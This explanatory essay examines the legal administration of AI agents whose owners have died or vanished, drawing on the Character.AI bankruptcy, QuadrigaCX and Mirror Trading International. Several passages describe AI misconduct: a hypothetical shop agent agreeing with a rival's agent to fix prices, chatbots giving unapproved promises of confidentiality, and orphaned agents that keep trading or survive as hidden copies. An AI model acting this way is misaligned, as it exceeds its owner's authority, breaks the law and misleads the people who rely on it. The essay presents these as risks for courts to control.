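Some of the agent's casual assurances are more binding than they look. If it told a customer in writing that it would hold a price for 60 days, the message may be a firm offer under US sales law, which a merchant cannot withdraw early even if the customer paid nothing to keep it open. A statement that a saddle fits a particular bicycle can be a warranty. Promises of privacy, such as those made to Character.AI's users, may be enforceable under consumer law. A court can also enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it and lost money.

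Other assurances have no legal force. The agent may have told a regular customer that the shop would "look after" them next time. It may also have reached informal understandings with other companies' agents, for example that a courier would accept parcels an hour after the agreed deadline. If the two businesses followed this practice for months, a court might use it to interpret their contract. A single exchange between the agents would carry much less weight.

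The administrator must not honour an unlawful commitment. Suppose Dana's agent and a rival shop's agent agreed never to sell a certain chain for less than $40. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from fixing prices, and no court would enforce the agreement. The administrator should remove the $40 minimum from the agent's instructions immediately, preserve the messages and take legal advice before contacting the rival. An administrator who knew about the arrangement and left it in place for another week could become a participant in it.

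The administrator should not keep a lawful promise out of kindness alone, because the money belongs to Dana, her heirs or her creditors. They should keep it only if doing so is likely to be worth the cost to those people and does not favour one creditor over others of the same rank. Evidence that somebody relied on the promise strengthens the case for keeping it, since there is little to gain from honouring a promise its recipient has forgotten.

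Suppose the agent promised to exchange a tyre for free if it did not fit. The exchange costs $20, and the customer spends $300 a year. A conservator should honour the promise, and so should a personal representative who hopes to sell the business. A trustee who is closing the shop has no future sales to protect and should refuse, unless the promise is enforceable.

A permanent 20% discount for one of Dana's friends is harder to justify. A conservator could continue it if Dana would have wanted that and can afford it. A personal representative should normally end it, because the discount would reduce what her heirs or creditors receive.

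English law sometimes requires officers of the court to give up a legal right when using it would be unfair. In *Ex parte James* (1874), a creditor had paid money to a bankruptcy trustee because of a mistake about the law. The trustee was legally entitled to keep the money, but the court ordered him to return it. So even if an agent's assurance had no legal force, an English trustee might have to return money that a customer had paid because of it.

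### Dana's customers and suppliers

The administrator should ship the prepaid orders, because shipping costs $800 and refunds would cost $12,000. The business would still have the parts after giving refunds, but even if it resold them all at the original price, it would have to spend $800 shipping them to the new buyers and would end up no better off.

The supplier orders are a closer decision. The table assumes that Dana's business is solvent and that the suppliers would charge $9,000 for cancelling.

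| | Take the goods | Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Sales over four months | $58,000 | None |
| Cost of the goods | −$45,000 | None |
| Extra administration | −$10,000 | None |
| Computing, at $900 a month | −$3,600 | None |
| Cancellation charges | None | −$9,000 |
| Result | −$600 | −$9,000 |

Both options lose money, but taking the goods loses $8,400 less than cancelling. That advantage disappears if sales are about 14.5% below the forecast. It also disappears if sales match the forecast but take about two and a half months longer, because each extra month costs $3,400 in administration and computing.

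The administrator should find out who made the forecast. If the agent made it and also chose the goods, the administrator should compare it with last year's sales. If sales fell 30% short of the forecast, the $600 loss would become $18,000. Taking the goods is still cheaper on average as long as the chance of that shortfall is below about 48%, assuming that sales otherwise match the forecast. An administrator who has to protect creditors might still reasonably prefer the certain loss of $9,000.

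The business should have enough cash for the four months, because the $14,200 it can spare would cover its extra running costs of $13,600 even if it sold nothing. A personal representative would have little extra time if sales were slow, though, because some states allow them to run an unincorporated business for only four months without a court order.

Before accepting either result, the administrator should ask the suppliers for better terms. A supplier that can easily sell the goods to someone else may settle for much less than its share of the $9,000. If the settlements totaled less than $600, cancelling would be cheaper than taking the goods. Another shop might also take over the orders. Even if it paid nothing for them, the estate would avoid both losses as long as the suppliers agreed to release Dana's estate from the orders.

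Insolvency lowers the cost of cancelling the supplier orders. Suppose that in variant C the company also owes a bank $100,000 on an unsecured loan, and the trustee's basic costs are $10,000. Leaving aside the value of any other stock, $49,200 of the $60,000 remains after those costs and $800 for shipping. If the trustee rejects the supplier orders, the suppliers' $9,000 in damages is added to the bank's $100,000 claim, and each creditor receives about 45 cents on the dollar. Cancelling therefore costs the estate about $4,060 instead of $9,000.

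If sales matched the forecast, taking the goods would still be about $3,460 cheaper than rejection, but sales 6% below the forecast would erase that advantage. The trustee would also need permission to run the business for four months at the creditors' risk, so rejection is probably the better choice. If unsecured creditors were going to receive less than about 6.7 cents on the dollar, rejection would be cheaper even if sales matched the forecast.

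Whether to ship the prepaid orders also depends on who the customers are. If they bought for personal use, their deposits rank ahead of the bank's loan, and a trustee who didn't ship would have to pay them $12,000 before the bank received anything. The bank should therefore support shipping, unless the parts would fetch more than $11,200 in a clearance sale. If the customers are bicycle shops buying for resale, they rank equally with the bank and the suppliers, and the bank would do better if the trustee instead sold the parts and shared the proceeds among all the creditors, provided the parts would fetch more than about $4,600 in total.

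## Court cases involving AI companies and digital assets

No known court case involves a general-purpose AI agent left to act alone, but three cases each involve part of the problem. Character.AI went bankrupt while millions of people were still using its chatbots. QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, lost the only man who apparently knew how to access its money. The head of Mirror Trading International, a South African investment scheme, disappeared, leaving behind members who believed a trading bot was making them rich.

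### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters. The characters include children's cartoon characters and chatbots that present themselves as therapists, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as case 26-11603, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

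Chapter 11 normally leaves a company's managers in charge. The company becomes a "debtor in possession", with most of a bankruptcy trustee's powers and duties, and needs the judge's approval for major steps such as selling the business. A judge can bring in a trustee for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement, but Character.AI still had its own chief executive in December. The case is therefore an example of court supervision without a neutral person taking over. Archblock, which develops programs for lending and trading without a bank, also filed for Chapter 11, in February 2026. It had more than $100 million in liabilities and less than $10 million in assets, according to Law360's *Archblock LLC*, and asked for an orderly wind-down.

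The chatbots stayed online, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company told users that paid subscriptions would continue and billing would not change for now. It would close the platform if no buyer offered to keep it running. A company in Chapter 11 can carry on its ordinary business without asking the judge first, unlike a trustee in a liquidation. In variant C, Dana's company could use the same rule to keep its agent working, but only if somebody was left to manage the company.

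#### The bids

The company sold its assets in two parts. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. For the consumer platform, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder on 14 November, one day after the firm was incorporated. The firm offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The firm would also receive a $350,000 fee if the company sold the platform to someone else.

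Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Its final bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about two and a half times the cash in the opening offer, made 17 days earlier. Immersive Holdings will buy the platform if the first deal does not close.

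#### The chat histories

The platform comes with chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The data also includes IP addresses, location-related information and risk scores for users the company had flagged. On 20 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that state law bars the company from selling chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also argued that the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards that state law requires for companion chatbots.

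The opening agreement gave them good reason for concern because, according to Hong, it neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited what the buyer could do with the data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract for other bidders had already omitted all nine conditions the states wanted.

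Character.AI replies that it is not selling to a data broker. User information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and past chats. After the auction, the company announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets part of the objection, but roughly 19 million US accounts could still move, presumably including those of children who gave a false age when signing up.

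Both sides have reasonable concerns. Many users would be upset to lose their chat histories, and a buyer would pay less for a platform without them. But the users confided in one company and may not trust the next. One compromise is to transfer a person's chats only after giving that person a real chance to refuse. In RadioShack's 2015 bankruptcy, state attorneys general raised a similar objection to the sale of customer data. The resulting deal limited the sale mainly to recent customers' email addresses and let those customers opt out.

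#### The privacy ombudsman

Bankruptcy law has a procedure for this kind of dispute. If a company has told consumers that it will not transfer their personal information, it can sell that information in bankruptcy only if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy or the court approves the sale after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing. To approve the sale, the court must find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

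Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 27 October, the United States trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Three days later, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

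The judge later ordered the appointment, and the United States trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the notice of her appointment to 18 November, 37 days after the bankruptcy began. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), she is to review any proposed sale of accounts, chats or AI-related assets and advise the judge on how it would affect consumers' privacy. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a 30 November release in which North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, announced that she must report before any sale.

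Thomson is the closest the case comes to a neutral administrator, but she can only advise. She cannot run the platform, change how the chatbots behave or stop the sale herself. A judge could appoint a similar adviser for an agent that has lost its principal. If Dana's brother were settling her estate and wanted to sell the business, for example, the judge could leave him in charge and ask an independent expert to check which customer messages the buyer would receive.

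#### The chatbots' own promises

In two reported cases, Character.AI's chatbots made promises about privacy that probably nobody at the company had approved. The United States trustee's office quoted a chatbot that described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and told users it would share nothing without their permission. According to Jones, a chatbot posing as a therapist told two consumer groups testing it that anything they shared would stay private, and added, "That's a promise."

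These assurances resemble the casual commitments Dana's agent might make, but on a far larger scale. It is unclear how much they matter in the bankruptcy. The rule on selling personal information depends on a policy the company disclosed to consumers, and a judge might not treat a chatbot's reply as part of that policy. State consumer law may help users more, since a false promise of confidentiality can be deceptive whether a person or a program made it.

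#### Models trained on the chats

The attorneys general also asked Shannon to exclude from the sale any models trained on the sensitive data. Jones supports this because deleting the chats would not necessarily remove what a model had learned from them, and personal details can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. He cites two orders obtained by the Federal Trade Commission. One required WW International and its Kurbo weight-loss programme to destroy models built with data from children under 13, and the other required Everalbum, a photo app company, to destroy models built from users' biometric data.

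Those companies accepted the orders in settlements, so the orders are weak precedents for a judge who also has to protect creditors. Without its models, the platform might attract no bids. The ombudsman or the judge could start by finding out which models are affected. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, and either of them could ask to see those records.

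The problem should be much smaller for Dana's business. Her agent uses a developer's model and keeps customers' messages in separate files, so an administrator could delete or withhold those files before selling the rest.

#### The latest ruling

Character.AI had asked to keep secret who was backing its opening bidder, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. In the week before the auction, Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Any judge approving the sale of an AI agent should also ask who is backing the buyer, because the buyer would acquire the agent's access to customers as well as its software.

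As of 5 December 2026, that was the latest known ruling on the sale, and no chat histories had been transferred under it. Shannon was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around 31 December.

### QuadrigaCX

Gerald Cotten ran the cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX largely by himself. He was apparently the only person with the keys to the offline wallets where it was supposed to keep most of its customers' cryptocurrency. He died in India on 9 December 2018. The company did not announce his death until 14 January 2019, and its website kept accepting deposits until later that month. An AI agent that has lost its principal might also keep taking customers' money, although QuadrigaCX used ordinary software rather than an AI agent.

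The company asked a Nova Scotia court for protection from its creditors on 31 January. Only five days later, on 5 February, the court paused claims against the company and appointed the accounting firm EY as monitor. By then, 58 days had passed since Cotten's death, long enough for Dana's agent to take 8,700 outward actions.

Under the Canadian procedure, a monitor supervises the company and reports to the court while the directors normally stay in charge. The day after EY's appointment, the company accidentally sent 103 bitcoins, then worth about C$470,000, to offline wallets that it could not open. EY reported the mistake to the court the following week and took custody of the remaining coins. An order putting EY in control of the coins on the first day might have prevented the loss. For an AI agent, a short first order covering only the payment accounts would serve the same purpose.

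EY traced the offline wallets through public blockchain records and found that they had been almost empty since April 2018, eight months before Cotten died. The missing keys therefore accounted for little of the loss. In April 2019, the case became a bankruptcy with EY as trustee, which gave EY fuller powers to pursue the assets.

Staff of the Ontario Securities Commission, the provincial markets regulator, concluded in a June 2020 report that Cotten had committed fraud. He had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist, and used it to trade with his own customers. When he lost those trades, he had to pay real customers with other customers' assets. These trades accounted for about C$115 million of the at least C$169 million that customers lost. He lost another C$28 million by trading customers' assets on other exchanges.

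The exchange owed more than 76,000 customers a total of C$215 million, and EY had recovered about C$46 million by the time of the regulator's report. Much of the recovered money came from payment companies that still held the exchange's funds, and from property that Cotten's widow agreed to give up. EY made a first payment in 2023 of about 13% of each accepted claim. It valued cryptocurrency claims at April 2019 prices, so a customer who had deposited one bitcoin received about 13% of its price at that date, although bitcoin was worth about five times as much by 2023.

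In December 2022, somebody moved about 104 bitcoins out of the supposedly inaccessible wallets. EY was reportedly not responsible. If so, someone else had the keys or had found a way to get them. An administrator should therefore replace an agent's credentials even if everyone believes only the dead owner had them.

### Mirror Trading International

Mirror Trading International (MTI) took bitcoin from members around the world and promised returns of up to 10% a month, which it attributed to an AI trading bot. South Africa's financial regulator advised members to withdraw their money in August 2020. MTI's chief executive, Johann Steynberg, travelled to Brazil later that year, and his colleagues lost contact with him in December. Some members applied to a court, which put the company into provisional liquidation before the end of the month and issued a final order in June 2021.

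Investigators found no profitable trading behind the returns shown to MTI's members, and there is no good evidence that the advertised bot ever existed. The liquidators' main task was to recover 1,281 bitcoins from a broker in Belize that had frozen MTI's account months earlier. They sold the coins in 2021 for about 1.1 billion rand, or roughly $75 million. According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, MTI had taken in at least 29,421 bitcoins, although it had used some of them to pay earlier members.

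In 2023, a South African court declared the scheme unlawful and its agreements with members void. Members therefore could not claim the profits MTI had promised. The ruling also gave the liquidators a basis to demand money back from members who had taken out more than they put in.

An administrator should not rely on the owner's description of an agent. The owner's website might advertise an AI agent that is really a few simple scripts and a contractor who answers messages. The administrator would then need the contractor's cooperation more than the model developer's.

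The liquidators of Alameda Research, the trading firm linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had to deal with automated systems that still worked. Alameda and FTX filed for Chapter 11 in November 2022 under a new chief executive, John Ray. Alameda had borrowed through Aave, a blockchain lending program that allows a borrower's collateral to be sold automatically when it falls below a set level. According to the analytics firm Arkham, the liquidators removed spare collateral in January 2023 while trying to close a loan, which triggered sales of tokens worth about $72,000.

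The sum was tiny compared with the billions that FTX's customers lost, but the mistake resembles QuadrigaCX's transfer of 103 bitcoins. In both cases, people with legal authority over the money gave an instruction without understanding how the system would carry it out. Pausing Alameda's software would not have prevented the sales, because Aave's program would have kept running. An administrator therefore has to check which outside systems can act on the estate's property before moving any of it.

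### How the cases compare

| | Character.AI | QuadrigaCX | MTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the case went to court | Legal, regulatory and operational problems | Founder's death, followed by a shortage of funds | Chief executive's disappearance |
| Speed | Court supervision from the day of filing; ombudsman after 37 days | Monitor 5 days after the request and 58 days after the death | Provisional liquidation within weeks of the disappearance |
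| Who had control | Existing managers, with an ombudsman to advise the judge | Directors under a monitor, then a bankruptcy trustee | Court-appointed liquidators |
| Treatment of promises | Subscriptions continued; privacy promises still in dispute | Customers' coins became money claims at 2019 prices | Agreements void, so no promised profits |
| Recovery | Bids of over $32 million and $20 million, awaiting approval | About C$46 million recovered; first payment of about 13% | 1,281 bitcoins, sold for about $75 million |

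The courts in the QuadrigaCX and MTI cases acted fairly quickly once someone applied to them. Most of QuadrigaCX's 58-day delay came before the company applied for protection, when no emergency procedure could have helped. For an AI agent that has lost its principal, an early warning to relatives or the host may save more time than a faster hearing.

Control was easiest at Character.AI because the managers already knew the business and the accounts, so the case provides little evidence about how an outsider would take over an agent. EY did take over from outside, and its experience suggests that an administrator can secure money long before understanding how the business worked. But neither EY nor MTI's liquidators had to rewrite the instructions of software that chose its own next steps, or decide whether it was safe to leave running, and none of the cases tests those parts of the proposal.

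The poor recoveries at QuadrigaCX and MTI are a bad guide to what Dana's customers can expect. Fraud had caused most of the losses before either court became involved, and cases like these attract attention because so much money is missing. Dana's $60,000 is in an ordinary bank account and her 40 customers' parts are in stock, so an administrator who gained access to the money and the parts in time could deliver every order.

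## Costs, and how an appointment ends

An administrator's fees normally come out of the estate. The uniform act on commercial real estate receiverships (reproduced with the drafters' comments by the law firm Troutman, 2025) lets a judge pay a receiver's reasonable and necessary fees from the property before secured lenders receive their share. If the property does not produce enough, the judge can order whoever asked for the receiver to pay the rest. The judge can also order a person whose conduct made the appointment necessary to pay, for example someone who wasted the property.

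Petitioners can therefore lose money by asking for help. In the California Court of Appeal's *Lee v. Wien Bakery LLC* (2013), a receiver had taken over a business whose owner owed Lee money. The business earned too little to pay either Lee or the receiver, and the court upheld an order making Lee pay the receiver. A 2017 California decision, described by the law firm Buchalter, also allows a judge to charge a party long after approving the receiver's final accounts. Another firm, Allen Matkins, concludes that receivers should settle at the start who will pay if the estate cannot. Customers with as little at stake as Dana's would be unwise to petition without a ruling on that point.

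A Chapter 7 trustee receives only $120 for a bankruptcy with no assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Bill Extending Bankruptcy Judgeships, Hiking Fees* (2026). The fee had been $60 since 1994, an amount the U.S. Congress estimated would be worth over $125 today. Some trustees can afford such cases because they also handle larger ones, but an administrator appointed for a single AI agent could not spread the cost this way.

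### What an appointment would cost

Reported fees vary widely. In a 2014 California Court of Appeal case, the trial judge had let a receiver charge his standard rate of $495 an hour. San Luis Obispo County's *FY 2026-27 Fee Schedule* sets a rate of $265 an hour for county lawyers' work on conservatorships with an estate. In a California case listed by the legal database Leagle, two debtors argued that the receivership estate should have paid the total bill of $88,253.31.

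An illustrative budget for Dana's business is $15,500, which covers 20 lawyer hours at $400 an hour and 30 administrator hours at $250 an hour. The table shows the same budget for an agent that holds only $3,000, and how much the result changes with the rates and hours.

| Budget | Cost | Share of $60,000 | Share of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lawyer hours at $400, 30 administrator hours at $250 | $15,500 | 26% | 517% |
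| Same hours, lawyer at $265 | $12,800 | 21% | 427% |
| Same hours, administrator at $495 | $22,850 | 38% | 762% |
| 3 lawyer hours and 4 administrator hours at the original rates | $2,200 | 4% | 73% |

Even Dana would struggle to afford the first budget, which is $1,300 more than the $14,200 her business can spare after paying its suppliers and shipping the prepaid orders. Cancelling the supplier orders for $9,000 would leave $34,700 after the same fees. The administrator might therefore have to cancel the orders for lack of cash, although taking the goods would be $8,400 cheaper if sales matched the forecast. Otherwise, the lawyer and the administrator would have to wait until the goods sell to be paid.

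Probate can be cheaper than this. California's *Probate Code section 10810* allows the estate's lawyer 4% of the first $100,000 for ordinary services, and the state's *Compensation Of Personal Representative* (2010) allows the personal representative the same fee. On a $60,000 estate, the two fees total $4,800, or 8%. The judge can allow more for extraordinary work, which might include tracing an agent's copies and credentials.

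A full appointment isn't worth the cost for the agent with $3,000. The petitioner would have to pay $12,500 after the estate ran out of money, and even seven hours of professional work would use up most of the estate. Under the California scale, the representative would earn $120, which covers less than half an hour at $250 an hour. Simas & Associates' *What is a Receivership?* describes receivership as generally uneconomical unless the sum involved justifies the expense or the threatened harm exceeds it. An agent with little money can still threaten serious harm, but a court order for the host to switch it off would usually address that at lower cost.

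### Cheaper choices for small estates

Many states let heirs collect a small estate by signing an affidavit, or sworn statement, without asking a court to appoint anyone. The Judicial Council of California's *Maximum Amounts for Determining Eligibility for Summary Succession Procedures* sets the main limit for personal property at $208,850 for deaths since 1 April 2025. Arizona's limit is $200,000, according to KEYTLaw's *Arizona Small Estate Affidavit for Personal Property (Under $200k)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0624*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the limit at $150,000, excluding most motor vehicles. If Dana owned the business in her own name, its $60,000 would fall within all three limits, unless her stock and other property pushed the total over them.

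An affidavit may arrive too late to control the agent. In Arizona, the heir must wait 30 days after the death, and Justia's *Small Estates Laws and Procedures* describes the same wait elsewhere. Dana's prepaid computing lasts 21 days. Arizona's law also requires people to pay debts and hand over physical property and certain financial documents, so a host could argue that it does not cover a login. The Illinois procedure has no waiting period and covers intangible property, but it is unavailable if anyone has applied, or plans to apply, to open a formal estate. A family that needs a special administrator to stop the agent may therefore lose the cheaper procedure.

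Whoever signs the Illinois affidavit must list the known debts, pay valid claims in order before the heirs receive anything, and compensate anyone who loses money through the signer's mistakes. Dana's brother should stop the agent's purchases and read its messages before signing, because some of its promises may be debts.

A court could also appoint a public administrator, where one exists. San Luis Obispo County's lawyers charge the 4% scale for estate matters, so they would collect $120 on $3,000. Taxpayers would presumably cover any further cost. Such an office may also have no one who knows how to secure an AI agent.

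One officer could handle many similar agents more cheaply, although this would probably need new legislation. Suppose one host has 200 orphaned agents, each holding $3,000. If a common procedure cost $31,000 to set up, twice the budget for Dana, and each agent then needed one administrator hour, the total would be $81,000. That is $405 per agent, or 13.5% of the money each one holds. The officer would have to keep the estates separate, since one owner's funds should not pay another's debts, and would need a substitute for any dispute between two of the agents.

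The cheapest option is a plain shutdown. Someone with authority tells the bank to stop payments, cancels the agent's keys and lets the prepaid computing run out. An heir could shut down the $3,000 agent this way in an afternoon and keep nearly all the money.

### Whether shutdown is nearly always better

A sceptic could argue that courts should switch off every orphaned agent. Shutdown stops the agent from making new promises, costs little and requires no judgment about whether the software is reliable. It also works better for Dana than it first appears, because a person could ship her 40 prepaid orders in less than seven hours, at ten minutes each.

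The sceptic is right that most small agents should be shut down, and anyone who wants to keep one running should have to explain why. But shutting down Dana's agent would leave the orders unshipped, and someone would still need authority over the stock, the bank account and the customer list. An administrator can therefore be necessary even after the agent is shut down.

Goods in transit cause a similar problem. If the agent alone receives arrival notices and customs questions, a shipment may sit at a port while storage charges accumulate. The administrator can start by redirecting those messages to a person, which might take a day.

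The case for shutdown is weakest when people depend on the agent and nobody can replace it quickly, as might happen if it controls the heating in a block of flats. Leibo and colleagues describe agents that could become embedded in payment systems or important supply chains, and compare them to banks that are too big to fail. They also warn that a useful agent can become harmful without supervision, because the agent or the world around it may change. An agent that people depend on should therefore run only until a replacement is ready, and the judge should set a date for the replacement.

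### What happens to the agent at the end

No known statute sets out what an administrator must do with an AI agent when the appointment ends. The table is a proposal based on the ordinary duties to return property, protect information and account for money.

| Ending | Credentials | Copies and memory | Personal data and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to an heir | Cancel the administrator's and issue new ones to the heir | Give the heir the working copy | Transfer business records; separate Dana's private messages |
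| Return to Dana | Cancel the administrator's and issue new ones to Dana | Return the current copy and the one saved on the first day | Return everything, including a log of the administrator's instructions |
| Sale | Have the buyer open new accounts | Transfer one working copy and delete the spares | Transfer only customer data the buyer may lawfully receive; keep a sealed copy of the logs |
| Shutdown | Cancel all of them and remove the agent's registrations | Keep one sealed archive and delete the rest | Keep the logs until claims are settled; delete data nobody needs |
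| Abandonment | Cancel all of them first | Return the inactive files to the owner | Remove customer data first, but keep the evidence |
| Passage to the state | Cancel all of them unless the state decides to run the agent | Give the files to the responsible office | Keep records that would help a late claimant |

If Dana recovers, she should not simply switch the old copy back on. It would have no record that the administrator had cancelled an order or changed a price, and it might repeat work already done. An heir has a similar problem, because the agent's memory may still list Dana as the person in charge.

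Under the uniform receivership act, a good-faith buyer keeps the property even if a higher court later reverses the order approving the sale, unless a court put the sale on hold first. That security makes a business worth more. It would not protect the buyer against a forgotten copy of the agent that was still emailing customers, so the administrator should state in writing which copies they found and deleted.

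Cancelling an agent's credentials does not remove its identity. South warns that an agent whose access has only been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, which leaves a dormant threat. For example, a supplier's system might still list Dana's agent as an approved buyer and accept it again if someone issued a new key. After a shutdown, the administrator should ask each supplier to delete that entry.

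Under *11 USC 554*, a bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is burdensome or nearly worthless, after notice and a hearing. Best Best & Krieger's *A Bankruptcy Trustee's Power to Abandon Property of the Estate* explains that abandoned property returns to the debtor's ownership. Property that the debtor listed but the trustee never dealt with normally goes back to the debtor too, when the case closes. Abandonment is therefore risky if the debtor is a company with no managers, because an agent that the trustee left working would again have no principal.

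### The final account and discharge

Utah Code's *Final report of receiver* (2025), which follows the uniform act, requires a receiver to describe what they did and list the property they started with and received later. The report must also list payments, including those to professionals, disposals of property, and distributions to creditors. If the court approves the report and the receiver has distributed all the property, the receiver is discharged.

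The court can also require other information, and for an AI agent it should ask for a list of every credential with proof that each one no longer works, the location of each known copy, the name of whoever holds the logs, and any outstanding promises. The administrator cannot prove that no secret copy exists, so the report should describe how they searched for one.

A receiver who pays ordinary creditors usually cannot finish quickly, because the uniform act generally requires notice to creditors, who then have at least 90 days to submit claims. An agent could stop work months before its administrator's appointment ends, and the administrator should keep the agent's logs until the appointment ends. According to the drafters' comments, discharge ends the receiver's duties but not their liability for acts that immunity does not cover. Someone should therefore keep the sealed archive until the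 deadline for suing the administrator has passed.

### When no owner appears

If Dana died without a will or any living relatives entitled to inherit, whatever remained after her debts would normally pass to the state (escheat). In England and Wales, such property generally goes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, as does the property of a dissolved company. The state would receive the agent along with the money, but the office handling it would have little reason to run a bicycle shop. It would probably sell the stock and leave the agent switched off.

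Hu and Fangting imagine a version for agents on blockchains in which, if an agent has no heir and a vote for a new steward fails, it passes to a commons run by verified humans. They also predict bounty markets, where whoever recaptures an ownerless agent becomes its owner.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues for that second idea. He says an AI system needs an owner because an owner has a reason to maintain it and can pay its taxes and liabilities. When the creator can be traced, he argues, the creator should own it, since the prospect of profit encouraged the creator to build it. That reason is weaker when the link between creator and system is lost. A creator who loses a system by accident did not expect to lose it, so a rule giving it to somebody else would not have discouraged the investment. A creator who hid the link may have been trying to evade tax or liability.

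Fagan would give an untraceable system on a private server to whoever controls the server. On a shared cloud service, where the hosting company has no special reason to improve the system, the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody would own it. That person could sell it to someone who valued it more. If capturing a system cost more than it was worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. Fagan opposes automatic state ownership because the state would still have to secure the system before controlling it, and without competitors it would have little reason to hurry. He acknowledges that anti-hacking laws would have to change.

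The proposal has one clear advantage over a court appointment, since somebody might act even when there is no estate to pay a lawyer. But it needs a reliable way to tell that an owner is gone. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun was unknown for several days and then came forward. Under a strict first-possession rule, a stranger could have owned the agent by then.

Courts have faced a similar choice over sunken property. In *Hener v. United States* (1981), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, three groups of divers competed for silver that a barge had spilled near Staten Island in 1903. Judge Sofaer preferred the law of salvage, which gives a rescuer temporary possession and a reward, to the law of finds, under which the first person to take possession of abandoned property owns it. He wrote that the law of finds encourages people to act secretly and hide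 what they recover, because a previous owner or a rival could take all of it. He let two of the groups search separate areas and left ownership for a later hearing.

Salvage law also presumes that an owner who has lost control of property still owns it. In *International Aircraft Recovery, L.L.C. v. The Unidentified, Wrecked and Abandoned Aircraft* (2000), a private collector and his companies had spent over $130,000 on a navy bomber that crashed in 1943. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that the US government still owned the plane and could refuse their help. The result was hard on the collector, but a similar presumption would protect Dana while she was in hospital and unable to answer messages.

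Secrecy is more tempting with software than with silver. A person who broke into Dana's server could delete the invoices that identified her, claim that the agent was untraceable, and keep its customer list. Fagan treats decrypted access as easy to verify, but an agent, unlike the silver, can be in two places at once. If two people hold working copies, neither copy shows who was first.

A court-supervised version of his proposal would avoid most of these problems. The finder would report the agent, help the host stop it and preserve its records, and receive a fee from the agent's funds or a public bounty. The court would advertise for the owner and transfer the agent only if nobody came forward by a deadline. This would need legislation, since maritime salvage does not cover servers on land. It would also be slower than Fagan's rule, but speed matters much less once the agent has stopped.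 For an agent that nobody can stop, it may be better to pay a bounty for technical help than to offer ownership as the reward.

### Keeping the appointment temporary

An appointment can continue without anyone deciding that it should. The owner is absent and cannot object, the heirs may be hard to find, and the agent may earn just enough to pay the person supervising it. Half an hour of supervision a day at $250 an hour costs $3,750 every 30 days. Four months of this would add $15,000, nearly as much as the original budget, even if the administrator acted honestly throughout.

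Some existing rules limit how long an order can last. Each English order over a missing person's affairs, for example, lasts at most four years. The uniform receivership act sets no fixed end date for a receivership. It lets the court end one that circumstances no longer justify, but requires interim reports only if the judge orders them. A judge supervising an AI agent should order these reports from the start, with the fees to date on the first page.

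The order could also expire after 90 days unless the administrator shows what has changed, who is looking for a permanent owner and why the agent should not be shut down. But if only the administrator's authority expired, the agent could keep trading with nobody in charge. The host should set the agent's credentials to expire on the same day as the order, and renew them only when it receives an extension signed by the judge. The administrator would need to arrange cover for any task that could not safely stop that day.

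## Arranging for a successor in advance

An administrator spends much of the first week learning what the owner already knew, such as which accounts the agent uses and what it has promised. An owner in good health could record most of this in an afternoon. The owner can also choose who takes over, which a statute or a judge would otherwise decide. Legislators could require similar preparation. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would set rules for companies that AI agents run.

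### What an owner can do alone

Dana should name the same successor in her will, which covers her death, in a durable power of attorney, which covers a stroke, and in the hosting contract, which gives the successor access to the agent. Naming her brother in one document and a friend in another could leave the host with two people to obey. If an LLC owns the business, its operating agreement should also admit the successor as a member when Dana dies, so that the uniform act's 90-day countdown to dissolution never starts. She also needs a substitute in case her brother is unavailable.

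A sealed envelope of passwords goes out of date whenever Dana changes one. It would be better for her to give her brother, as successor, a separate login that stays inactive until the handover, and to seal only the recovery codes for her email and phone, which can reset everything else. With his own login, he would not have to impersonate her.

He would also need to know what the agent can do. Surapani and colleagues describe a record for each agent that includes its owner and operator, the tools it may use, where it keeps its memory, whether it may create subagents and which actions need a person's approval. The record has to be kept current, because if Dana lets the agent make payments in March, a January record will omit the access that matters most. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend fresh approval whenever an agent gains a new tool.

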